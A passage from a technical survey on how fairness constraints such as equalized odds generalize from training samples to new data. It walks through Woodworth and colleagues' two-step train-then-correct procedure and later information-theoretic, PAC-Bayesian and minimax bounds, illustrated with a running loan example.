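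There is less evidence for images. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares training methods with correction on two collections of face photographs, but it measures demographic parity rather than equalized odds. Correction might have an advantage with very large networks. In Veldanda and colleagues' experiment, a network had memorized its training photographs, so the fairness penalty had nothing to reduce. A correction fitted on separate photographs would still have errors to work with, although it would have to estimate the rate for blond men from relatively few examples.

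## Training under the constraint and then correcting

Correcting a predictor after training is not enough when the predictor has lost information that a fair rule needs. Training under a fairness constraint avoids this, but the constraint applies only to the sample, and an algorithm that searches many rules may pick one that looks fair on that sample by chance. Woodworth and colleagues therefore train under the constraint on one half of the data and then correct the predictor on the other half.

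### The goal

Write L(h) for the error rate of a rule h on the population. Let Y* be the rule in H with the lowest error rate among those that satisfy equalized odds exactly on the population. Given a permitted excess error ε and a permitted gap α, the learner must, with high probability, produce a predictor Ỹ such that

L(Ỹ) ≤ L(Y*) + ε and Γ(Ỹ) ≤ α.

Suppose Y*, the best exactly fair rule in H, misclassifies 20% of applicants. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the bank needs a rule that misclassifies at most 22% and whose group rates differ by at most five percentage points. The bank never learns what Y* is, and its own rule may lie outside H.

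### The procedure

1. Split the sample at random into halves S₁ and S₂. (Equal halves only simplify the formulas.)
2. Step 1 is constrained training. Among the rules in H with a gap below α_n on S₁, choose the one with the fewest errors on S₁. Call it Ŷ.
3. Step 2 is post hoc correction. Choose the four probabilities p_ŷa that minimize the expected errors on S₂ while keeping the gap on S₂ below a second tolerance, α̃_n.
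4. For each new applicant, compute Ŷ, look up A, and approve with probability p_ŷa.

In Example 1, the most accurate rule approved all women and no men, and correcting it produced a rule no better than a coin flip. Step 1 rejects the original rule because of its 100-point gap. If α_n is below 80 points and the sample is large, step 1 returns the rule that approves everyone with a guarantor, which misclassifies 20% of applicants and is already fair.

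Step 2 does not need the features X, so the bank can repeat it as new repayment records arrive, without retraining the model.

The tolerance α_n has to be wide enough for Y* to pass, since even an exactly fair rule shows a gap on a sample. The proof uses 2√(2 log(64/δ)/(n · min P_ya)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 10,000 past applicants, a smallest cell of 5% and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 34 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The excess comes from the same loose inequalities that inflated Lemma 1. S₁ has about 250 people in the smallest cell. By the normal approximation, a fair rule with rates near 50% would usually show a gap of no more than six to nine points on either outcome.

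### Lemma 3: what step 1 guarantees

Lemma 3 states that, with high probability and for some constants C₁ and C₂, the rule from step 1 satisfies

L(Ŷ) ≤ L(Y*) + C₁ √((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / n),

Γ(Ŷ) ≤ α_n + C₂ √((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / (n · min P_ya)).

(The main text of the paper omits P_ya from the second formula, but the appendix restores it.)

The proof starts with Y*, which has no gap on the population. By Lemma 2, its gap on S₁ is probably below α_n, so the learner is allowed to choose it. The learner picks the allowed rule with the fewest errors on S₁, so Ŷ makes no more errors there than Y* does. The proof then extends both properties of Ŷ, its small gap and its error relative to Y*, from the sample to the population. Lemma 2 does not apply to Ŷ because the learner used S₁ to choose it. The proof instead needs the gaps and error rates measured on the sample to be accurate for every rule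 in H at once, and it uses the VC dimension of H to show this.

The two bounds differ because the estimate of the error rate uses all n/2 people in S₁, while the estimate of each group rate uses only the people in its cell. If the smallest cell contains 5% of people, the VC term is about 4.5 times as large in the fairness bound as in the error bound, ignoring constants.

Bounds of this form are still standard for training under a constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) replaces the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) proves that the sample gap in equal opportunity is within about √(VC/n) of the true gap for all policies in a class at once.

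### Lemma 4: what a correction can cost

By Lemma 4, if a rule h has a gap of at most α on the population, the error rate of the best exactly fair predictor derived from it exceeds h's by at most α.

The proof again plots each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. The higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates define a new point, to the right of both groups' points and below them. If the new point lies above the diagonal, it falls inside both groups' triangles, each formed by (0, 0), (1, 1) and the group's own point, so the bank can bring both groups to it by randomizing. No false positive rate rises by more than α and no true positive rate falls by more than α, so the error rate rises by at most α.

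Woodworth and colleagues assume for this argument that h has a true positive rate of at least 50% and a false positive rate of at most 50% in both groups. They call this assumption harmless, and the lemma does hold without it. If the worst point falls below the diagonal, the bank can ignore the original answers and approve each applicant at random, with probability equal to the higher false positive rate. This random rule is fair and makes no more errors than the worst point.

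For the original rule in the loan example, the worst point combines the women's false positive rate of 40% with the men's true positive rate of 75%:

| Rule | Errors per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 180 |
| Best correction | 236 |
| Correction to the worst point, as in the proof | 295 |
| Upper limit from Lemma 4, with a gap of 27.5 points | 455 |

The limit is loose here because each correction changes the rates of only one group per outcome. The increase in error comes much closer to the limit when a small group has the worse rates. Suppose a rule is perfect for men, who are 99% of applicants and half of whom repay, but wrong about 10% of the women who repay and 10% of the women who default. The best correction makes the rule wrong about 10% of the men as well. This raises the overall error rate by 9.9 percentage points, and Lemma 4's limit is 10 points.

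The rule in Example 1 has a gap of 100 points, so Lemma 4 gives no guarantee for it. Step 1 therefore has to limit the gap before step 2 removes the rest.

### Theorem 1: the two steps together

By Lemma 4, the best correction of Ŷ has an error rate of at most L(Ŷ) + Γ(Ŷ), and Lemma 3 bounds both terms. Step 2 must also find a nearly optimal correction using only S₂, which adds a small error that does not depend on H. Theorem 1 combines these:

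L(Ỹ) ≤ L(Y*) + C₁ √((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / (n · min P_ya)),

Γ(Ỹ) ≤ C₂ √(log(1/δ) / (n · min P_ya)).

To reach an excess error of ε and a gap of α, it is therefore enough, up to constants and for a fixed δ, to have

n = (VC(H)/ε² + 1/α²) / min P_ya.

The fairness bound no longer contains the VC dimension, because step 2 chooses only four numbers. Woodworth and colleagues prove this by treating every possible correction as a mixture of 16 fixed rules. A more direct way to see it is to compare a corrected rule's group rate on S₂ with its rate on the population:

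γ^S₂_ya(Ỹ) − γ_ya(Ỹ) = (p_1a − p_0a) × (γ^S₂_ya(Ŷ) − γ_ya(Ŷ)).

The factor p_1a − p_0a lies between −1 and 1, so if the estimates of Ŷ's four group rates from S₂ are accurate to within three points, the estimates for every possible correction are too. The bank needs accurate estimates of only four rates, for a single rule that it fixed before looking at S₂, so the number of rules it rejected before choosing Ŷ does not affect the accuracy of those estimates.

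The VC dimension still affects accuracy. When step 2 removes any unfairness left by step 1, it adds errors, so the final rule's error bound contains min P_ya, unlike the error bound for Ŷ.

Woodworth and colleagues' bound divides by the share of the smallest cell, but some later bounds grow faster as the smallest group shrinks. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) studies gaps between whole groups and gives a sufficient sample size that grows with the inverse square of the smaller group's share. For a share of 5%, the factor is 400 instead of 20. This bound is steeper because the analysis weights each person by the inverse of their group's share. Woodworth and colleagues avoid this by first counting the people in each cell and then treating each rate as an ordinary average.

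### Theorem 2: why step 1 may not be enough

Lemma 3 gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't establish whether step 1 becomes less fair as H grows. Theorem 2 shows that it can. Its hypothesis class contains one fair rule and many slightly unfair ones, each using a different feature. In the loan example, let p be the share of the smallest cell, say women who repay.

| | Fair rule | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
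| Error rate among women who repay | α | α |
| Error rate among everyone else | α | 0 |
| Overall error rate | α | pα |
| Gap on the population | 0 | α |

The rivals' mistakes about women who repay are independent of one another, so in a large enough class some rival will by luck make no mistakes on the sample. That rival looks perfectly accurate and therefore perfectly fair, so it satisfies the fairness constraint at any tolerance. Step 1 then returns an unfair rival unless the fair rule also makes no mistakes on the sample.

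Theorem 2 concludes that, with probability at least one half, the rule from step 1 has a population gap of at least about

3 log(|H|/5) / (4n · min P_ya),

where |H| is the number of rules. With 10,000 applicants in step 1, a smallest cell of 5% and a million rules, this comes to 0.018, or 1.8 points. Each rival would make about nine mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is about one in 9,500. Of the million, around 105 make none, while the fair rule makes about 183 mistakes. The learner is practically certain to choose an unfair rule.

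Woodworth and colleagues write that the theorem suggests Lemma 3 has "the correct dependence on the problem parameters". The theorem doesn't establish this, because its lower bound shrinks like log|H|/n, while Lemma 3's upper bound shrinks like √(VC/n). A class of a million rules has a VC dimension of at most 19, so for the same numbers Lemma 3's bound is about 19 points plus α_n, ignoring constants.

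A gap of 1.8 points is also too small to show why a bank would need step 2. With 500 people in the smallest cell and approval rates near 50%, one rate has a sampling error of about 4.4 points either way. A bank that set α_n at five points would accept every rival even without a lucky sample, and it would be right to, since each rival's gap is within the tolerance and each makes a twentieth as many errors as the fair rule. H would need about 27 trillion rules to push Theorem 2's bound above 4.4 points, but 45 yes-or-no settings are enough to define that many.

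The lower bound is small because the rivals are almost always right, and rates near 100% vary little between samples. The effect is larger when the rates are closer to 50%. Suppose each of a million rivals approves 60% of men who repay but 46% of women who do, a gap of 14 points. The rivals all make the same decisions about men, but their decisions about women are independent of one another. They also refuse 90% of defaulters in both groups. The fair rule approves 60% of repayers in both groups but refuses only 70% of defaulters, so it is less accurate.

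The sample has 500 women who repay, and the tolerance is five points. If the men's approval rate in the sample is 60%, a rival passes when it approves more than 55% of these women. Each rival has about a one in 45,000 chance of passing, so roughly 20 of the million pass, and step 1 picks one of them. On 10,000 new applicants, the chosen rule would most likely approve between 42% and 50% of the women who repay, and the bank would see the gap and correct it.

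In this version the hidden gap grows like √(log|H|/(n · min P_ya)), which is consistent with Lemma 3. So the paper's conclusion about step 1 is right, although Theorem 2 proves only a weaker version of it.

### Is the procedure statistically optimal?

Woodworth and colleagues call the procedure "nearly-optimal" in their abstract and "statistically optimal (up to constant factors)" in their introduction. To prove this, they would have to show that no other method can always reach the same ε and α with substantially less data. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) proves such a result for a post-processing method under demographic parity. Woodworth and colleagues instead point out that the 1/(α² · min P_ya) in their sample size matches the amount of data needed to detect a gap of α. This suggests that the procedure is optimal but does not prove it.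 A learner could be fair by returning a constant rule without looking at the data, so a lower bound has to require accuracy as well as fairness.

Such a bound seems to hold when α is small. Suppose a useful rule favours women by slightly more than α in one population and favours men by as much in another. A learner without enough data to tell the two populations apart must either leave the gap or move the rule a long way towards a lottery and lose much of its accuracy. The term 1/(α² · min P_ya) is therefore necessary unless the bank tolerates a large excess error.

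The error term can also be unavoidable. Suppose women are a small minority, and predicting which of them will repay takes a complicated rule that the men's records don't help the learner find. The learner must rely on the women's records alone, so its error on women exceeds the best possible by about √(VC/(n · min P_ya)). Equalized odds then requires the men's error rates to match the women's, which extends the excess error to the whole population.

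Both arguments assume that the bank wants a very small gap. If it accepts a larger one, Theorem 1 can require far more data than constrained training alone. By Lemma 3, step 1 alone needs about VC/ε² + VC/(α² · min P_ya) examples. The table compares this with Theorem 1 for a VC dimension of 100 and a smallest cell of 5%. It leaves out the constants, so only the ratios between the columns are meaningful, and they are rough.

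| Permitted excess error ε | Permitted gap α | Constrained training alone | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 20,010,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 840,000 | 808,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1,200,000 | 20,002,000 |

The two-step procedure needs about a fiftieth of the data when the bank cares more about fairness than about a little extra error, but about 17 times the data when the bank cares more about accuracy.

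The last row results from Theorem 1 setting the tolerance α̃_n at the level of sampling noise. Step 2 then removes nearly the whole gap, even if the bank would have accepted ten points, and by Lemma 4 this removal adds errors. The bank can avoid this by setting α̃_n at about half the gap it is willing to accept. If Ŷ already meets that limit on S₂, step 2 can leave it unchanged, and the excess error is again about √(VC/n). With that adjustment, the optimality claim is plausible for loose tolerances as well as strict ones, although the paper does not prove it for either.

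### When the second step matters

For a simple class such as income cutoffs, which has a VC dimension of 1, Theorem 1's fairness bound is no better than Lemma 3's. The bank then uses half of its training data on step 2, which has little to correct. Linear rules on 140 features have a VC dimension of 141, and for them step 2 reduces the sampling part of the fairness bound by a factor of about 12.

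Lemma 3 guarantees nothing if the VC dimension is larger than the number of people in the smallest cell, as it is for large neural networks. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that large models for face recognition and medical diagnosis overfit to fairness objectives. Once a network has memorized its training data, the constraint in step 1 has no effect, and any fairness must come from step 2. Theorem 1 still guarantees a small gap for the final rule, but its error bound is then too large to guarantee any accuracy.

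Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that this failure can be unavoidable. In their model, each person has many features. One combination of features predicts the outcome equally well in both groups, while a second has a different relationship to the outcome in each. For some settings of the model, any linear rule that a method learns and that separates the training data with some margin relies so heavily on the second combination that its worst-case error is at least 50%. A fair rule that separates the data exists, but no method can pick it out from the others.

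A two-phase procedure succeeds in the same model. It fits one linear classifier per group on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining them, subject to equal average scores across groups for people with the positive outcome. This supports correcting with a few numbers on fresh data, but not constrained training, because the first phase has no fairness constraint.

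Wald and colleagues also tried a variant on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds on land or water backgrounds, with the background as the protected attribute. In an ordinary classifier, a fairness penalty stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit the training data perfectly. In the two-phase version, the penalty reduced the gap in false negative rates by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. Both phases used the entire training set, so the improvement came from having only two numbers to adjust in the second phase rather than from fresh data.

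Using fresh data for the second step may not be enough if that step can still change the whole model. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to train a network without constraints and then fine-tune all of it on held-out data with a fairness penalty. With that many adjustable weights, the network might memorize the held-out data too, so the paper proposes fine-tuning only the last layer.

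Srebro and Woodworth joined Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) in extending the idea to other constraints in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They note that the original correction works because adjusting a few numbers can make any classifier satisfy equalized odds with a modest loss of accuracy. Many other constraints lack this property. Their method fits the model on one dataset and uses a second to decide how heavily to penalize violations of each constraint. They prove that the violation on new data depends on the number of constraints, not on the complexity of the model.

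They compared this with using all the data for both purposes, on four datasets with different constraints, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The figures below are for the simpler of their two practical algorithms. A negative violation means the model did better than the constraint required.

| Dataset and model | Worst violation on test data, in points: shared data | Separate data | Test error: shared data | Separate data |
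|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings, lattice | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult, neural network | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data clearly reduced the violations in three of the four cases, and in those cases the error rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Cotter and colleagues chose neural networks larger than the tasks required so that the networks would overfit. But the linear model also benefited, probably because it had 140 features and only 1,459 training examples. The benefit depends on the size of the model class relative to the data, not on whether the model is a neural network.

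In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) ran a version of the two-step procedure with logistic regression on the Adult dataset. The protected attribute was sex, with random noise added to it for privacy. Running both steps on split data gave less discrimination at every privacy level than running step 1 alone on all the data, but also lower accuracy. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because the privacy noise makes a model look fairer in step 1 than it is, and their step 2 also corrected for that.

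### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 1 requires solving step 1, which is usually computationally intractable. It also requires the bank to know A for the people in its data and for each new applicant. Finally, it assumes that H contains an exactly fair rule and that the examples are independent draws from the population.

The existence of a fair rule is easy to satisfy, since a constant rule is enough, but the guarantee is only as good as the best fair rule in H. In the guarantor example from *Attainability and Optimality*, the only fair deterministic rules are constant, so Theorem 1 promises only about 50% accuracy. The procedure can do better, depending on α_n. With unlimited data, the outcomes are:

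| Step 1 tolerance α_n | Rule from step 1 | Accuracy after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 points | Approve everyone or no one | 50% |
| Between 20 and 60 points | Approve men with a guarantor and women without one | 60% |
| Above 60 points | A more accurate rule that refuses all women or approves all men | At most 60%, and 50% if it ignores the guarantor for either sex |

A stricter limit in step 1 can produce a worse final rule, because it excludes the predictor that step 2 could have turned into the best fair one. In the theorem, α_n depends only on the amount of sampling noise, so the theorem doesn't help avoid this problem. A bank could try several values of α_n and compare the corrected rules on a third set of data.

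Mozannar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting step 1 choose a random mixture of rules from H and comparing the result with the best fair mixture. The theorem also extends to a class whose best useful rule is slightly unfair. If that rule has a gap of three points, the bank can widen α_n by three points so that the rule passes. By Lemma 4, this raises the final error bound by at most three points and leaves the fairness bound unchanged.

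Independent draws are harder to obtain in lending. The bank in the loan example lent to all 1,000 applicants, but a real bank normally knows only how the loans it approved turned out. If its old rule refused women more often than men with the same prospects, the women in its files were selected more strictly than the men. Both halves of the sample then have the same bias, so step 2 equalizes the rates among past borrowers but may leave a gap among new applicants. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal that gap.

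## How far fairness in training carries over to new data

Lemma 3 relies on the VC dimension of H, so it guarantees nothing about the fairness of large neural networks on new people. Later researchers looked for guarantees that also depend on the data and the learning algorithm.

They study the fairness generalization gap, which is a rule's unfairness on new people minus its unfairness on the training sample:

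Γ(h) − Γ^S(h).

In the example with a million rival rules, the learner chose a rule whose group rates differed by 14 points on the population but by at most 5 on the sample. The rule's fairness generalization gap was therefore at least 9 points.

### Why unfairness is harder to bound than error

The error rate is an average over the bank's 1,000 applicants, so each counts for a thousandth. Unfairness is an absolute difference between averages over separate cells, so a person in a small cell counts for more. For example, only 100 women in the sample default. If the bank changes its decision on one of them, the error rate moves by 0.1 percentage points, while the women's false positive rate moves by 1 percentage point.

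A proof must also bound each rate from above and below. Suppose the bank knows only that its rule wrongly refuses at most 20% of repayers in each group. It might be refusing 20% of the women and none of the men. An upper bound is enough for ordinary error, and many standard results provide only that.

Authors also differ in how they combine the gaps for the two outcomes. The original rule in the loan example has gaps of 15 points among repayers and 27.5 among defaulters. Woodworth and colleagues take the larger, 27.5. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, add the two, which gives 42.5. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, weight each gap by the share of people with that outcome, which gives 18.75 because 70% of applicants repay. The weighted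 version can hide unfairness on a rare outcome. If only 5% of applicants defaulted, a 40-point gap in false positive rates would add two points to the total.

### Fairness overfitting on COMPAS

Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute. They compared ordinary training with three regularizers, which are penalties added to the training loss to make predictions depend less on sex. All four methods were noticeably less fair on new data than on the training data, especially when the training sample was small. This generalization gap was slightly smaller for some regularizers than for ordinary training, but larger for others, sometimes twice as large.

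A regularizer can make a rule fairer on new people even if it widens the generalization gap. Suppose ordinary training leaves 15 points of unfairness on the sample and 17 on new people, while a regularizer leaves 2 and 6. The gap doubles from two points to four, but unfairness on new people falls from 17 points to 6. The larger gap does make the training figure a less accurate estimate of unfairness on new people.

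The small samples explain much of the overfitting. In the version of COMPAS that Bastian and colleagues used, about 20% of defendants are women and about 36% of those women reoffended, so a sample of 250 would contain only about 18 women who reoffended.

Laakom and colleagues also tried balancing each training batch to contain as many women as men. The table gives the difference between average predictions for women and men on test data, in percentage points. This difference measures demographic parity, not equalized odds.

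| Regularizer | 250 training examples: ordinary batches, balanced | 1,000 examples: ordinary, balanced | 2,500 examples: ordinary, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6, 4.2 | 3.5, 0.9 | 2.6, 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1, 5.9 | 10.1, 2.2 | 9.8, 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8, 10.6 | 13.8, 12.5 | 13.6, 12.6 |

They describe the reduction as consistently an order of magnitude, but this is true only of the first two regularizers with larger samples. It is also unclear whether balancing works by reducing overfitting. Balancing helps DiffDP and HSIC most at 2,500 examples, where overfitting should be mildest, and without it HSIC leaves about ten points of unfairness at every sample size. Balancing probably improves the training itself, since a penalty computed from a batch with few women is noisy.

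### Bounds based on what the model reveals about its data

The theory in the same paper uses mutual information, which measures how much the trained model W reveals about the training data. It is zero if the learner ignores the data, and large if someone could reconstruct many of the records from the model. For equalized odds, the simplest form of the bound is

expected generalization gap ≤ √(2n · E[1/(n_min + 2)²] · I),

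where I is the mutual information in nats (units of natural logarithm) and n_min is the number of people in the sample's smallest cell. The 2 prevents division by zero when a cell is empty.

Laakom and colleagues define the gap between training and new data slightly differently from Γ − Γ^S. They compare the training figure with the same rule's average on fresh samples of equal size, so chance differences between groups affect both figures. For instance, suppose an exactly fair rule approves 80% of repayers. In samples with 40 men and 60 women who repay, the two groups' approval rates will differ by about 6.5 points on average. If the bank fixed this rule in advance, Γ − Γ^S would average about −6.5 points, while their version would average zero, as it should for a rule that cannot have overfitted.

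The proof starts from how much replacing one record can change the unfairness measured on the sample, which is at most 2/(n_min + 2) for equalized odds. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of a function of independent variables by the effect of changing each one, so it limits how much the measured unfairness varies. A general inequality about mutual information then gives the bound.

For demographic parity, the corresponding term is 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For a given total, it is smallest when the groups are equal. With 1,000 people, the bound is about 1.6 times as large for an 800–200 split as for an even one, and five times as large for a 950–50 split. The bounds that Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2017 already contain the share of the smallest cell, though Laakom and colleagues believe theirs is the first generalization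 bound for fairness to make the dependence on group balance explicit.

Lemma 3 also depends less strongly on the smallest cell's share of the data, p. It divides by √p, whereas the mutual-information bound for equalized odds is roughly √(2I/n)/p. With 10,000 applicants and a smallest cell of 5%, the mutual-information bound is already 28 percentage points for a model that contains one nat of information about its training data. The extra factor of 1/√p arises because the proof treats every record as though it could change the smallest cell's rate, although most records belong to other cells.

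The mutual information between a dataset and millions of network weights is hard to compute, so Laakom and colleagues derive a version of the bound that uses only measured unfairness. They arrange the data in pairs, flip a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into training, and estimate how much the difference in unfairness between the two halves reveals about the coin flips. For each sample size, they used 21 sets of pairs and 50 sequences of flips for each set, or 1,050 training runs. The bound stayed close to the observed generalization gap for methods aimed at demographic parity and at equalized odds, and for demographic parity it rose almost in proportion to the gap.

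This is good evidence that the bound captures what drives fairness overfitting. But a bank would have little reason to compute it, because the calculation needs the unused member of each pair, and with those records the bank could measure its model's unfairness on people outside the training data.

### Looking at the same data repeatedly

In practice a bank trains a model, checks its group rates, adjusts a setting and trains again. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* covers this case for demographic parity. If the final model reveals at most κ nats about the protected attributes and features in the sample, and the groups have population shares p₀ and p₁, then the expected difference between the sample gap and the population gap is at most

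(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √((κ + log 2) / (2n)).

When the bank updates the model several times, κ is the sum of the information each update reveals, given everything the bank has already seen. This sum still holds if the bank stops early or picks the best-looking version at the end, because those choices reveal nothing more. With 10,000 applicants split 80% and 20% between two groups, one update that reveals 10 nats gives a bound of about 14 points, and five such updates give about 31.

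The proof is short and sound. It applies a standard inequality to each group's average and adds the two results. It assumes the bank knows the true group shares. The same argument would work for equalized odds if κ also covered the outcomes and the shares P_ya replaced p₀ and p₁, but the bound would be larger.

Keeping κ small is difficult. The bank has to count every use of the data, including any validation scores and group rates it bases decisions on. Ordinary training does not limit how much the weights reveal about the data, so the bank would have to add noise or compress the model to set a limit. Hiding the protected attribute is not enough, because a model can reveal almost nothing about the applicants' sex and still overfit their other features, which makes the measured gap unreliable.

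### Certificates that come with the model

Bastian and colleagues wanted a bound that the learner could compute from its training data and minimize directly. They used PAC-Bayesian theory, which concerns a randomized predictor that draws a new rule from H for each applicant. The learner fixes a probability distribution π over the rules, called the prior, before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution ρ, called the posterior. The further ρ is from π, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the more the learner may have overfitted.

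For a rate measured on m people, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(sample rate ‖ true rate) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

where kl is the divergence between two coins with those chances of heads. The true rates that satisfy this inequality form an interval around the sample rate. Bastian and colleagues compute an interval for each group and take the largest possible difference between a rate in one interval and a rate in the other. This gives their bound for randomized predictors.

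The table shows the bound for a randomized rule that approves 30% of defaulters in each group, assuming KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and 95% confidence.

| Applicants | Men and women who default | Certified limit on the false positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 and 100 | 39 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 and 1,000 | 13 points |
| 100,000 | 20,000 and 10,000 | 4 points |

The certificate covers only the mixture as a whole, so the individual rules in it can be unfair. In an example adapted from Bastian and colleagues, a bank flips a coin to choose between two rules, one that approves all men and no women and one that approves all women and no men. If the bank flips the coin for every applicant, men and women each have a 50% chance of approval and the gap is zero. If it flips once and applies the chosen rule to everyone, the gap is 100 percentage points.

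Many organizations want a deterministic rule instead of a randomized mixture. The natural choice is a majority vote, which approves an applicant when rules with more than half of the total weight approve them. A classical inequality bounds the vote's error rate at twice the mixture's but gives no useful lower bound. Suppose every man who repays has a 10% chance of refusal under the mixture. Among women who repay, one in six has a 60% chance and the rest have none. The average is 10% for both sexes, but the majority vote refuses none of these men and 17% of these women.

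To obtain bounds in both directions, Bastian and colleagues start from an identity that Leblanc and Germain had published in 2025. Let r be the mixture's average refusal rate in a cell, q₁ the same average among people whom the vote refuses, and q₀ the average among those it approves. Then

refusal rate of the vote = (r − q₀) / (q₁ − q₀).

For the women in the example, this is (0.10 − 0) / (0.60 − 0), or 17%. The values of q₀ and q₁ are unknown, but the weights of the votes limit them. With three equal votes, a refusal needs at least two of them, so q₁ is at least 2/3 and q₀ at most 1/3. With hundreds of small votes, both can be close to 1/2, and the resulting interval is much wider.

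The training method minimizes a weighted sum of the bound on error and the bound on unfairness. The bounds hold for every ρ at once, so the bank can try any number of weightings without invalidating them. For a majority vote, the method first trains the mixture and then adjusts the weights, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero, so that they split less evenly.

Bastian and colleagues tested this on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS, a survey of medical spending, with two protected attributes for each. They report that the bounds were tight for both error and unfairness, except for the majority vote on MEPS. MEPS has 41 features, compared with 6 to 10 in the other datasets, and each feature contributed ten thresholds to the vote, so the theory predicts a wide interval. For randomized predictors, their bounds were about as tight as those from an earlier PAC-Bayesian method, or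 tighter. On several datasets, the majority vote made fewer errors than the mixture but was less fair.

On a small dataset, the model with the smallest bound on unfairness may be one that makes little use of its inputs. The experiments selected models by this bound, which can be smallest for nearly constant rules. German Credit has 1,000 records, and its training set includes about 120 people under 25. At 95% confidence, the bound for demographic parity can be as low as about six percentage points for a rule that approves everyone, but no lower than about 24 points for a rule that approves 70% of each age group.

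### Enforcing fairness on separate data

A bank can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring fairness on separate data. Cotter and colleagues do this by using a second dataset to set the penalties for fairness violations. Once the first dataset and the training algorithm are fixed, each setting of the penalties produces one model. The second dataset therefore only has to give accurate rates for those models, no matter how many weights they have.

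Equalized odds needs four penalties, since each of the two gaps can go in either direction. If the bank tries ten values for each, it compares 10,000 models. With 250 people in a cell of the second dataset, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured rate of a single model within 8.6 points of its true rate with 95% confidence. For all 10,000 models at once, the margin is 16 points, and for 100 million models it is 21. Setting aside the second dataset leaves the bank less data for fitting the model.

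If the bank already has a score and only needs a cutoff for each group, it can get much sharper guarantees. Suppose it has fresh records for m people in a cell and sets the cutoff at the k-th lowest of their scores. The share of all future people in that cell who will score below the cutoff then follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution. This result is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores, provided there are no ties. Li, Zou and Zhang built their method FaiREE (2022) on results of this kind.

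With 300 men and 400 women who repay, the bank could set the cutoffs at the 60th lowest score among the men and the 80th lowest among the women. Each true positive rate will then be close to 80%, with a 95% probability that the gap between them is below about six points. This margin is about as narrow as the one from the normal approximation, but deriving it requires no approximation.

The guarantee assumes that the bank chose the two ranks in advance. If it searches many pairs of ranks for the most accurate one, it needs either a wider margin or more data. With one cutoff per group, the bank can control only one kind of rate. Once it has matched the true positive rates, the score determines the false positive rates, and matching both usually requires making some decisions at random.

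### The best that any method can do

These results are all guarantees for particular methods, and a better method might need less data. A minimax analysis identifies the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case over a class of populations. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* gives such an analysis for a relaxed form of demographic parity that allows a limited disparity between groups.

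The best rule under that constraint gives each group its own cutoff on the probability of repayment. Suppose men are 80% of applicants and the unconstrained rule approves them more often. The men's cutoff rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + t/(2 × 0.8) and the women's falls to 1/2 − t/(2 × 0.2), where t is just large enough to meet the tolerance. With t = 0.05, the cutoffs are 53% and 37.5%. The smaller group's cutoff moves four times as far because a change in its approval rate affects fewer people.

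A learner must estimate both the probabilities and the cutoffs, and the paper proves that the larger of the two errors sets the minimax rate. If the tolerance is loose enough for the unconstrained rule to satisfy it, the cutoffs stay at 1/2 and estimating them adds no error. Fairness may therefore require no extra data, though a strict constraint reduces accuracy somewhat even with unlimited data.

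The paper's own method reaches the minimax rate. On the Adult dataset, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, it kept the difference in approval rates just within the tolerance at every level except zero:

| Permitted difference | Difference on test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.8 | 79.1% |
| 4 points | 3.3 | 79.7% |
| 10 points | 9.6 | 80.5% |
| 14 points | 13.5 | 80.8% |

The paper leaves equal opportunity to future work, though its authors expect the ideas to carry over. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to equalized odds. It studies features that are whole curves, such as a measurement recorded over time, and limits the gap in either true positive rates or false positive rates, but not both at once. It reports finite-sample guarantees on both unfairness and excess error for curves that follow a Gaussian process.

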